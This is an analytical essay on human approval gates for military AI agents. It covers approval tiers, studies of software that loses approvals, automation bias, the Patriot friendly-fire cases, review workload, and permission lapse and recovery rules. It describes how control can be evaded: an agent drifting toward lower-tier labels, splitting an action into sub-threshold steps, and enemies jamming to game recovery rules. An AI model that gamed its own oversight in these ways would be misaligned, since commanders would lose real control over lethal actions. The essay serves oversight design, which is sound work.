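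Annett and Giordano recommend deeper human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy, with safeguards, when time is short. They do not say what to do when both are true, which is common in combat. One answer is for a human to decide earlier. For example, a commander can authorize interceptors to fire at incoming rockets over a bridge for the next six hours, much like setting a weapons control status. The case for this is strongest when the target is unlikely to be a civilian, as with a rocket in flight, and much weaker for a launcher beside a hospital. Even interceptors meant for rockets can hit the wrong target. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in the Iraq war shot down a British and an American jet after mistaking them for missiles.

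The staff could also grade requests by the consequences of delaying them. If a held request concerns a launcher that is firing, the gate should alert both officers at once and show how long the request has been waiting.

### Pressure to classify downward

Assigning actions to lower tiers makes an agent faster and its users happier, so many people have a reason to do it. A contractor may have to meet a response-time target, and a tired officer may want fewer interruptions. The agent can also come to favor lower-tier labels, without any intent to deceive, if it learns that calls labeled "reposition" succeed more often than calls labeled "reassign". It might also split the squadron's move into four smaller ones, each below the threshold, and tiers assigned to each action separately would not reflect the total.

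A simple defense is to have the gate, rather than the agent, assign the tier, and to log which rule applied. Someone outside the team that benefits from speed should own the definitions. In the 2015 collateral damage method, a target that has needed Level 5 analysis stays at Level 5, so staff cannot quietly downgrade it later. Srivastava proposes that when monitoring work exceeds capacity, the organization list what it cannot cover and send the list to a governing committee, without moving anything to a lower tier. Part of the budget would go to random audits, which for the division would mean an officer rereading a sample of tier 1 and tier 2 actions each week.

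A vendor or lawyer who fears blame may instead put everything in tier 4. Officers would then face as many requests as the agent can produce, and approval could become routine, as Richard and colleagues warn. The staff can look for both problems by tracking the share of actions in each tier. If tier 4's share suddenly shrinks while the fighting stays the same, someone should find out which definition changed.

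## Human approval as a condition for action

When an action needs a person's approval, the gate holds it until someone approves or refuses it. The person has to judge the request, and the software has to carry out the decision. Most writing about human oversight deals with the person, but in recent tests of civilian software, approved actions sometimes never ran and refused actions sometimes did.

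### What a decision obliges the software to do

*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) opens with a military example. An operations officer approves two requests to cancel strikes. The agent cancels one, then asks for approval again while the other strike stays in the plan. The agent has taken no action the officer refused, but the guns may still fire on a target the officer decided to spare.

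A decision therefore creates two obligations. The system must not do what the person refused, and it must finish what the person approved. Suppose the invented division's fires agent proposes to cancel three planned strikes because friendly troops are advancing. The fires officer approves canceling the strikes on a crossroads and a barn, but refuses to cancel the one on a ford. Deng and colleagues would record four things:

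- a version number v, so that a later decision replaces this one
- the approved actions A_v, here the two cancellations
- the refused effects D_v, here dropping the strike on the ford
- the conditions C_v under which the approval holds, such as the troops still advancing

Let τ be the agent's trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of its steps, and let done(τ) be the actions that the records show to be complete. The work still owed is

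P(τ) = A_latest(τ) \ done(τ)

or everything in the latest approval minus what the agent has finished. *Refusal safety* requires that no effect the person currently refuses occurs after the decision, even if the agent reverses it a moment later. *Bounded authorization completeness* requires the agent to finish every eligible action by a limit H:

F_H(τ) = 1 if a ∈ done(τ_0:H) for every eligible action a, and 0 otherwise

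An action is eligible if the person still approves it, it is still possible and its conditions still hold. If the agent cancels the strike on the crossroads and then stalls, P(τ) contains the barn and F_H is 0 when the limit passes.

Software that only prevents refused effects, or only completes approved tasks, can be useless. In Deng and colleagues' tests, a baseline that never acted caused none of the 100 refused effects but completed none of the 100 approved tasks, while one that always acted completed all 100 tasks but caused all 100 refused effects.

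A policy gate can enforce refusal safety by blocking the refused action. Completeness is more like the duty to warn the main force within five minutes, because the gate can do no more than raise an alarm when the time limit passes.

### How software lost people's decisions

Complete records from defense systems are rarely public, so Deng and colleagues tested retail, banking and office tasks. They looked for failures in the model that chooses each tool call, in the framework that pauses and resumes the agent, and in the workflow that acts on the person's answer.

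The researchers wrote 100 retail cases to test the models, with tasks such as canceling an order or changing an address. They ran each case twice from the same starting point, once with an approval and once with a refusal. They checked the shop's records and ignored the agent's own account of what it had done.

| Model | Approved tasks completed | Refused effects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
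| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Together the models completed 293 of 300 approved tasks and caused no refused effects. With no such failures in 100 runs per model, each model's true failure rate could still be as high as 3.7%. In one unfinished task, the agent canceled one order but asked again about another that the user had already approved, much like the agent in the military example. In another, the agent confused a customer's profile address with the address on an order. In a third, the agent stopped to report a price difference, which may have been right because new information can justify asking again.

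All 72 refusals also held when the researchers added urgency to some tasks and left an older, broader approval in the conversation in others. The agents completed all 72 matching approvals. In a larger set of 3,300 approval runs, the models completed 97.9%. When given a running ledger of approved and finished work, each model completed 150 out of 150, but on matched tasks the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

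An agent framework can fail to carry out actions that a human has approved. In tests of Google's Agent Development Kit, an agent proposed two cancellations in parallel and the user approved both. When both approvals were sent in a single reply, only one cancellation ran. This happened in all three tasks with all three models tested, while approvals sent in separate replies all worked. An officer who clears a queue with an "approve all" button might trigger the same fault.

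CrewAI, another framework, failed to run 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. It had saved the approval and the business data, but its scheduler no longer listed the approved step as work to do. All 672 refused actions stayed blocked. After the researchers repaired a copy of the code, all 672 approved actions ran. The runs repeat 42 tasks in different arrangements, so the 50% failure rate does not estimate how often CrewAI would fail in ordinary use. But pauses would be routine in a headquarters because officers take time to answer.

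A framework called Agno had the opposite fault. A bank customer approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment used up the reserve before the agent resumed, but the transfer still went ahead in all four approved runs with each model. In a related test, the customer withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one, but the old transfer ran before the framework processed the new message. The customer had changed the instruction in the conversation, but the earlier confirmation was stored separately and nothing had canceled it. A strike could likewise go ahead on an outdated approval unless the gate reevaluates the held request before releasing it, as Fatmi's does.

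The last test used public workflows for n8n, a tool that automates office work. Deng and colleagues selected 100 with approval steps they could interpret, and 59 of these allowed a fair comparison between "Approve" and "Reject". In four of the 59, the action ran after "Reject", a fault that an inspector who only looked for an approval step would have missed. Three never checked the answer, so they sent a customer a reply, queued a video and published a social media post. The fourth took its rejection branch, which recorded the status as "Approved".

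These numbers don't measure how often such faults occur in deployed systems, let alone military ones, because the researchers deliberately chose risky cases. They do show that even when a model obeys every refusal, the ordinary code around it can fail to pass on the human's decision. A military buyer could run the same paired test by approving a request once and refusing it once, then checking which commands reach a simulated gun each time.

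### Do reviewers really decide?

Even if software obeys every human decision, the results still depend on the quality of those decisions. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a system that deserves more trust.

In the most relevant experiment, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 West Point cadets, who are future Army officers, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, that they were told came from an AI system or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had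 done the same task in 2022.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was correct, and the public did so in 9.0%. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, adjusted for age, sex, skill at the task and views of AI.

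Both groups rejected correct advice in about 44% to 45% of trials, according to the paper, but this probably overstates their distrust. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should be about 524 trials with advice. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

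The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%). Whether the source was an AI system or a human made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. It is reasonable to trust a tested system more, but in the experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A vendor's exaggerated label on an approval screen could therefore mislead even a careful officer.

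Officers would not necessarily catch 92% of an agent's errors, because the cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer approving a strike request usually sees the agent's proposal first. The cadets also did only ten short rounds in a survey, while an officer might be reviewing the hundredth request of a night shift. The design could not detect errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system raised no alert. It also could not show that West Point's training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets had more background in AI and were already better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against the public's 52%, though the difference persisted after adjustment for both factors.

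In an earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, which leveled off among those who knew the most. A one-hour briefing on a new agent might therefore make staff more likely to trust it too much than they were before, although nobody tested briefings.

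A reliable agent may also make its reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review in which people made more of these errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Meaningless alerts can have a similar effect. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a radiation therapy machine that stopped so often for trivial errors that its operators got used to pressing "P" to proceed. During a real malfunction, one operator pressed it repeatedly and gave the patient several overdoses.

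An officer who rejects every machine output isn't a safe reviewer either, because rejecting a correct output can kill people. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, although, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as a civilian airliner.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the U.S. Army's system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Its record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq is an unusually well-documented case of people supervising software that proposes targets, though it is not a language-model agent. Two friendly-fire shots during the invasion killed three allied aircrew.

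On the night of March 22, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft's identification system and got no reply, most likely because of a power failure. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

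The crew had followed their rules of engagement. The British inquiry also blamed overly broad criteria for recognizing a missile and a set of identification codes that the battery had not loaded. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The person who decided to fire got nearly all their information from the system that had made the mistake. An officer who judges a strike request only from the fires agent's summary would be in much the same position.

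Commanders then tried to add a second check before firing, as Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who studied the incidents, describes in *Patriot Wars*. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the interceptor hit a Navy F-18.

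In this case nobody had meant to approve a shot. The standby setting was acting as a hold, so lifting it had the same effect as an approval. The same fault could occur with agents if, for example, an administrator restored the fires agent's credential after maintenance and this released every request in its queue. Turning a system back on should not release any pending actions.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not the 2003 Iraq war. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Software that mistook just one friendly flight in 20,000 for a target would have produced about two false targets alongside the nine real ones. A crew that approved every engagement would have been right nine times out of eleven and wrong twice,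 which is the 18% friendly-fire rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

Requiring human approval would not have been enough to prevent the mistaken Patriot engagements of 2003. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that in some of these incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. It blames the organization more than the individuals, because Army guidance made automatic engagement the default and training consisted largely of rote drills. Hawley adds that people are poor at monitoring a system that almost never requires them to act. A general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley had warned the Army in 1992, so he has an interest in being proved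 right, but the Defense Science Board also called for more operator involvement and control.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force allowed Patriot batteries to fire only with its specific authorization. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for batteries to get authorization first, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight, though luckily no more missiles came.

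### How much review a staff can do

A tired or hurried reviewer is likely to miss more, so the number of requests matters as much as the quality of the people. Suppose the division's agents submit 120 requests an hour and an officer needs 90 seconds to read and judge each one:

120 × 90 seconds = 10,800 seconds = 180 minutes of review per hour

Reviewing 120 requests an hour at 90 seconds each would require three officers working without a pause. A single officer could keep up only by cutting each review to 30 seconds, which leads to approving requests without properly considering them. If only a tenth of the requests go to a person, the load falls to 12 reviews, or 18 minutes of work per hour.

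Waiting times grow much faster than the load. Let ρ be the share of an officer's time that reviews take up. If requests arrive at random and review times vary a good deal around an average of 90 seconds, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a review starts:

W = 90 seconds × ρ / (1 − ρ)

| Requests reviewed per hour | Review time per hour | Average wait with one officer |
|---|---|---|
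| 12 | 18 minutes | 39 seconds |
| 24 | 36 minutes | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 36 | 54 minutes | 13 minutes 30 seconds |
| 120 | 180 minutes | The queue never stops growing |

If the reviewing officer is busy 54 minutes in the hour, the average request waits nine times as long as its review takes. Waits would probably be longer in battle, because requests arrive in bursts. A staff that wants quick answers has to leave its reviewers idle for much of the time, which is hard to defend when everyone is short of people.

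Reviewing a tenth of the requests is safe only if the division selects the ones that need review. A random tenth would leave about nine out of ten bad requests unreviewed. If the division selects by consequence tier, the other 108 requests can run under standing rules.

The alternative is to add reviewers, and a large command could add more than the division could. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that U.S. Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. Project Maven says targeting has since reached 5,000 in a single day. At 90 seconds each, 5,000 reviews would take 125 hours, or about 16 officers working eight-hour shifts. At 30 minutes each, they would take 2,500 hours and more than 300 officers. Volume alone therefore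 does not rule out human approval. Whether approval is feasible depends on how long a real judgment takes, and the published figures do not include the time people spent on each target.

### The argument from speed

Some people want fewer approvals even where a staff could manage them. They argue that war now moves at machine speed and that people are slower than machines, so human approval must be rare.

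Tadross and Jonker (2026), writing for Scale AI, a company that develops agents for military planning, argue in *Securing America's Decision Advantage* that commanders who review every data packet "in the loop" create "a fatal bottleneck". They want commanders to move "on the loop", where they set the intent and orchestrate the machines. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, wants commanders to give agents a mission and, once the agents have qualified on real missions, trust them to pursue it even when cut off. Humans would own the risk. The working example is a set of agents in Nichols's basement that search for underpriced computer hardware. It shows that a person can delegate shopping by intent, but shopping is quite different from a military mission.

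The claim about machine tempo is true of some fighting. Despite the criticism of Patriot, Hawley writes that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too fast for humans to take part directly, and that a mass attack could overwhelm operators who tried. But much of a division's work is limited by how fast vehicles move. The reconnaissance squadron needs ten minutes to start moving, so a 90-second approval hardly matters. Tadross and Jonker complain most about the two years it takes to write operational plans, which agents could cut to days without removing any approvals.

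People are slower at any one decision, but they can make some decisions in advance, as with the six-hour authorization for interceptors. Slowness is also sometimes useful, since a slower Patriot crew would probably have seen the Tornado's track change.

Even if both premises were true everywhere, the conclusion would also require that delay does more harm than the errors approval would prevent. The earlier break-even calculation shows that this depends on the action, so the argument supports rarely requiring approval only for particular kinds of action, and each kind needs its own evidence.

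The argument is harder to answer when it concerns competition, because a force that still asks for approval may lose to an enemy that has stopped asking. Tadross and Jonker compare this to a chess player who gets three moves for every one by the opponent. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, an essay for the National Defense University, reply that commanders are valuable partly because they can adjust the pace. Systems built for speed may fall into cycles of action and reaction that escalate beyond human control, especially when both sides use them. Extra moves are always an advantage in the chess comparison, but in a crisis they could start a war that neither side wanted. Annett and Giordano give no data, and their reply is strongest before fighting starts, because a commander under missile attack cannot slow the pace alone.

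Other critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same gap, that the targeting is too fast if people cannot keep up. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, they warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Civilian agencies have a milder version of this dispute, over staffing. MeriTalk (2026) reported in October that a Customs and Border Protection official wanted a human always in the loop, while an Agriculture Department official doubted that agencies had enough staff after cutbacks to put one at every step. The workload calculation supports the Agriculture official's doubt, but a staffing shortage is also a reason to run fewer agents.

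### When nobody answers in time

If an officer does not answer before an action becomes useless, the system has to act or abort. In the Patriot system, whoever selects the mode makes that choice in advance. Semi-automatic mode holds fire unless the operator approves (human in the loop), while automatic mode fires unless the operator intervenes (human on the loop).

Let q be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action runs and G the loss if a right one does not. Acting by default costs qL on average, and aborting costs (1 − q)G. Acting is better when

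q < G / (G + L)

If letting a real missile through carries a penalty of 500 points and shooting down a friendly aircraft carries a penalty of 4,500, the threshold is 500 ÷ 5,000, or 0.1. In 2003, two of Patriot's eleven engagements were wrong, so q was about 0.18 and aborting would have been the better default. If the same two errors had occurred alongside 100 engagements of real missiles, q would have been about 0.02 and firing would have been the better default. The right default can therefore change with the number of enemy missiles even when the software stays the same.

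Where law or orders require a person's decision, an agent cannot treat silence as approval, so a request to strike near a hospital has to lapse if nobody answers. The squadron screening the main force should also stay in place by default if a request to move it goes unanswered, since the lack of an answer is a poor reason to remove the screen.

An enemy may also prevent staff from answering approval requests by jamming the link or flooding them with decoys. This leads to unapproved actions if unanswered requests go ahead, and stops the defender from taking any action that needs approval if they lapse. Before choosing a default, the staff should consider which outcome the enemy would prefer.

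If an officer has not answered within 30 seconds, there is often time for the gate to pass the request to a second officer while the surveillance agent keeps tracking the target. Preparing the weapon in the meantime is riskier, as the order to ready the Patriot launchers showed. The log should record timeouts separately from refusals, because repeated timeouts mean the staff is overloaded, while repeated refusals suggest a problem with the agent. A late approval should reopen the request rather than authorize the action, because approvals go out of date. Deng and colleagues excluded failures caused by timeout rules, so their results do not show how well software handles such failures.

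### Review first, looser limits later

Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks and attacks those of enemies, is trying to settle these questions by experience. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, described the approach at a conference on October 12 (MeriTalk, 2026). Task Force Lexington began developing agents in April for a few jobs, such as data engineering, and has since mapped out an entire cyber protection team of agents. For each task, the staff asks whether the agent may do it alone or a human should check it. Eubank said all work currently has a human in the loop. The agents "check in" with human teams daily, people review their work, and the command retrains them where necessary. It plans to give the agents more autonomy as they prove reliable.

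Starting with full review is sensible because it limits the damage from early mistakes and produces a record of the agents' errors. But a daily check can happen hours after an action, as when an agent blocks a network address at nine in the morning and a person reviews the block at five. The published remarks do not specify which actions require approval beforehand. They also give no error rate or number of trials that an agent must meet before it gains more freedom.

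As the agents improve, their reviewers will see fewer mistakes and may check less carefully. A long run without corrections could then mean either that the agents are performing well or that the reviewers have stopped checking. Seeded errors, which R-BED requires, would help the command tell which.

There is already pressure to loosen the limits. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, told the same conference that the Army could not let potential fears keep it from fully embracing the technology, because attackers would use it anyway. That is a good reason to give defenders agents, but it does not show which actions the agents can take without approval. Pugh also announced forthcoming awards to two companies under Project Griffin, which is meant to move from detecting intruders to responding to them autonomously, either within parameters that a human operator sets or together with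 that operator. If the response runs without waiting for a person, the operator's main decision will be which parameters to set before the attack begins.

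## When a permission lapses and when it may return

Setting parameters before an attack and approving a single request both depend on facts that can change before the agent acts. The launcher may drive off, a clinic may open nearby, or smoke may hide the scene from the drone. A gate therefore needs one rule for ending a permission when the facts behind it change or can no longer be confirmed, and another for restoring it. The experiments on this subject come from web browsing, databases and simulated factory robots. The military material consists of proposals, one constructed scenario and press accounts of a real strike.

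### The gap between the check and the action

Computer security engineers call this problem "time of check to time of use". In the classic case, a privileged program checks that a user may open a file, then opens it by name. Between the two steps, an attacker makes the name point to a different file, so the program opens the wrong file even though the check was correct.

Agents widen the gap because a model may take seconds to choose an action. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, studied agents that operate web pages. On the Forbes homepage, for instance, an advertisement can load after the agent has chosen where to click, so the click lands on the advertisement. Let s_c be the state of the page at the check, s_u the state when the agent acts, and Bind(a, s) the thing that action a refers to in state s. The agent is vulnerable when

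s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

The same command can come to refer to something else after it is checked. A command to fire at a grid reference may refer to a rocket launcher at the check and to an ambulance a few minutes later. Checking only for a changed target would miss a second danger. If civilians walk up to the launcher, the command still refers to the same launcher, but the reason for approving the strike no longer holds. Jiang and colleagues describe a similar case in which a price rises while the "buy" button stays where it was.

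They found the weakness across the ten open-source agents they tested. Their software records changes to the page while the agent plans, then checks the record just before the agent acts. If a change could affect the action, the software aborts and tells the user. This cuts the time in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. It can't eliminate that time entirely, because there is no standard way to freeze a browser page while an agent decides, and the same is true of a battlefield.

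There is little research on this problem. A 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found only one other study devoted to it, *Mind the Gap* (2025). That study used 66 tasks to test rewritten prompts, a monitor that halts risky sequences, and a tool that combines the check and the action into one call. Together, the three remedies cut the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%. Combining the check and the action still looks useful for the division, because one call could measure the launcher's position again and send the mission without a pause for the model to reason in between.

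### Tying an approval to its facts

Suppose the surveillance agent reports the launcher's position and then turns its camera away. At 30 kilometers per hour, the launcher could cover the 300 meters to the hospital entrance in 36 seconds, before one officer finishes a 90-second review. Approval to strike a grid reference covers whatever is there later, so it is safer to approve a strike on a track, the tracking software's continuous record of one object, and have the authorization gate read the current position from it.

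The track is only one of the facts behind the approval. The division might tie each approval to the following:

| The approval names | It lapses when |
|---|---|
| Track 17 | The tracker loses the launcher or confuses it with another vehicle |
| The version of the model that identified the launcher | Engineers replace or withdraw that version |
| The versions of the rules and of the nearby no-strike entries | Someone adds a clinic next to the target or changes the 500-meter rule |
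| A limit of five minutes | The time runs out, even if nobody has noticed a change |
| One strike | The guns have accepted the mission |

The model version matters because the officers may have relied on a label it produced. If engineers withdraw a version because it mistakes fuel trucks for launchers, every approval that relied on its labels should lapse.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, built such ties into software for business databases. Each approval records its source, the state of the task, the version of the plan, the policy and an expiry, and it can be used only once. If a company approves paying an invoice and then blocks the vendor, the old approval no longer authorizes the payment. The researchers tested the protections by removing them one at a time. When someone had changed the database's permissions after the first check, the software rejected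 all 20 runs with the final recheck in place and allowed all 20 without it. The recheck took about 7 milliseconds. In another test, removing the one-use rule let a replayed approval cause a duplicate effect in all 20 runs. The runs repeated cases designed to trigger each fault, so they show what a protection does but not how often the fault would occur.

An approval that isn't tied to the conditions that justified it can remain in force after those conditions no longer hold. Deng and colleagues saw this happen with a bank transfer, which went ahead after the reserve it depended on was gone.

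In a database, Zhang and colleagues' software locks the relevant data, makes the change provisionally and discards it if the result doesn't match the approval. For remote services that don't allow provisional changes, the software can only detect a bad result and stop the steps that depend on it. Artillery has the same limitation. If a shell takes 45 seconds to land, a vehicle traveling at 30 kilometers per hour can move 375 meters before it lands, and the recheck before firing can't detect that movement.

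The gate should compare only the no-strike list entries near the target. If every edit to the list voided every approval, adding a church 40 kilometers away would void the approval for a strike at the bridge. Jiang and colleagues' software is similarly selective, aborting only for changes that could affect the pending click.

### Fresh approval, old facts

On February 28, 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. The main targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although commercial satellite images showed that walls separated it from the compound by about 2017. An analyst recorded changes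 at the site in 2019, but in a different system, according to the Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that the targeting platform had built-in alerts for analysts to re-verify old target information, and that commanders set the alerts aside to move quickly. These accounts rely on unnamed officials, and the Pentagon had not published its findings when they appeared.

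Each fact behind an approval needs its own age limit. An expiry on the approval itself would not have helped, because the approval was recent and the facts behind it were years old. The alerts apparently measured age correctly, but they left the permission in place. Holding every strike with an overdue identification would have forced someone to look at a newer image or sign an override.

CNN reported that much of the intelligence for the opening strikes was more than ten years old. With over 1,000 targets on the first day, a strict age limit on intelligence might have held hundreds of strikes at once, and commanders would have been tempted to switch it off. The staff can avoid this only by updating records before they need them, and it has to be clear whose job that is. Some personnel at Central Command expected the Maven system to detect outdated intelligence, Free Press Journal reports,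 while Palantir says that identifying such deficiencies is not its responsibility.

### Lose permission at once, regain it slowly

In a second article for the Modern War Institute, from August 2026, Oktenli discusses what should happen when the facts seem sound again. The example is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. Its data link drops, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke degrades its sensors, so the software correctly withdraws permission to engage. Then one clean position update arrives, or the link comes back for a few seconds. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, it restores full permission immediately.

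*Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes that software rebuild an agent's permission from the current state before every action, inheriting nothing from earlier checks. The design is right to block an action while a necessary fact is unobservable, but it lets execution resume when the fact becomes observable again. Oktenli would add a delay there, reducing permission immediately but restoring it only after evidence has persisted, an independent source has confirmed it, an operator has given fresh input, or some combination of these.

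The asymmetry exists because the two errors have different consequences. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) argues, for civilian agents, that a person can review a wrongly blocked operation and allow it later, but nobody can recall stolen data. The paper goes further than Oktenli by rejecting any automatic loosening of limits after a violation, because an attacker who can trigger the recovery procedure can use it to widen the limits. It proposes that the system instead stop, log the event and notify a person. That suits strikes, but staff would soon be overwhelmed if they had to restore permission for every drone camera by hand. The premise that a blocked operation can wait also fails for missile defense, where delay can kill people.

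Oktenli declines to give one recovery rule for all weapons and instead sets out a process in four parts. For the invented division, it might work as follows:

1. Define the evidence that each class of action needs. To keep following the launcher, the surveillance agent may need only a working camera. To request a strike, the fires agent also needs a confirmed identification, reliable navigation and a current no-strike list. Lawyers and officers review these lists before the agents enter service.
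2. Write separate rules for losing permission and regaining it. A failed mandatory condition takes effect immediately, while recovery requires evidence that lasts.
3. Tie the recovered permission to the evidence that earned it. If the track, sensor data, navigation solution, model version or policy changes before the action, the earlier grant no longer counts.
4. Attack the recovery rule in tests. Testers plot the agent's permissions over time while they jam, deceive and interrupt its sensors, and look for permission that returns too early.

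Regaining permission doesn't restore an old authorization. When the smoke clears, the fires agent may again submit strike requests, but the approval for track 17 should remain void. The tracker could have attached that number to another vehicle in the meantime, so the officers have to look again. In an earlier Modern War Institute article, Oktenli adds that control should shift toward a human whenever trust in the system's inputs falls.

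### Thirty clean seconds

Suppose the tracking software rates each track from 0 to 1, where 1 means near certainty that it is following the right object. Let Q(t) be this quality at time t in seconds. The division uses an invented rule for strike requests:

permission ends at t if Q(t) < 0.7

permission returns at t if Q(s) > 0.85 for every s from t − 30 to t

An enemy now jams the sensor for five seconds, stops for five and repeats. Quality falls to 0.5 during each burst and rises to 0.9 in between. With a single threshold of 0.7, permission returns six times a minute, for five seconds each time. Oktenli calls this permission flapping. An agent can easily send a request within five seconds, which is too short for an officer to reconsider anything. The enemy can also time the bursts to influence what the sensor detects while the agent is free to act. Under the 30-second rule, permission never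 returns, because no break in the jamming lasts longer than five seconds.

The rule has two parts, a higher threshold for recovery and a waiting time, and they deal with different problems.

| Rule | Quality wavers between 0.68 and 0.74 | Jamming for 5 seconds on, 5 off |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 0.7 | Permission flaps | Returns 6 times a minute |
| Lost below 0.7, regained above 0.85 | Stays lost | Returns 6 times a minute |
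| The same, after 30 unbroken seconds | Stays lost | Never returns |

Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis. A heating thermostat has one so that the boiler doesn't switch on and off every few seconds. The gap prevents repeated switching caused by noise near the boundary, but not switching caused by an enemy who lets the picture clear completely between bursts of interference.

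The waiting time lets an enemy block permission with brief, repeated jamming. One second of jamming in every 30 leaves clean spells of only 29 seconds, so a jammer that is on for about 3% of the time removes permission permanently. With a single threshold, the same pulses would remove it for only one second in 30. Oktenli supports slow recovery partly because intermittent jamming can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate, but this is equally a reason to worry about slow recovery.

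A compromise would be to count total clean time instead of requiring an unbroken stretch, for example by restoring permission once 50 of the past 60 seconds were clean. The one-second pulses would then do little harm, and the five-second pattern would still fail because it leaves only 30 clean seconds in each minute. But after a single ten-second blackout, permission would return as soon as the picture cleared, and two vehicles can change places in ten seconds. The staff would therefore need to rely more on the track check and the fresh approval.

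No waiting time protects against a good decoy, because a plywood launcher that never moves produces an excellent track for as long as anyone watches. Thirty seconds of clean tracking can establish that the picture is stable, but confirming that it is accurate requires another kind of evidence.

### Sahoo's Control Quality Score

The rule for a single track treats permission as on or off. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a graded version for military agents, in which the software continuously measures how well people control a group of agents and restricts the agents as control weakens. Six measures each run from 0 to 1, and the Control Quality Score is the lowest of them:

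CQS(t) = min(n₁(t), n₂(t), n₃(t), n₄(t), n₅(t), n₆(t))

The score sets one of five levels.

| Score | Level | What the agents may do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | Continue the mission |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated monitoring | Continue, with more frequent checks by people |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted autonomy | Take reversible actions only |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal autonomy | Protect themselves and hold position; anything else needs explicit authorization |
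| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Carry out a preset safe behavior, such as returning to base |

Software outside the agents enforces the levels, so an agent can't reason its way around them.

Sahoo illustrates the score with a constructed scenario in which eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing. Nobody flew or simulated the mission, and Sahoo says the measures still need empirical calibration.

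| Measure | Start | Minute 23 | Minute 28 | Minute 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n₁: agents understand orders as intended | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| n₂: corrections change what agents do | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| n₃: agents' beliefs match the operator's | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| n₄: allowance for hard-to-undo effects that remains | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| n₅: how recently agents and operator compared notes | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
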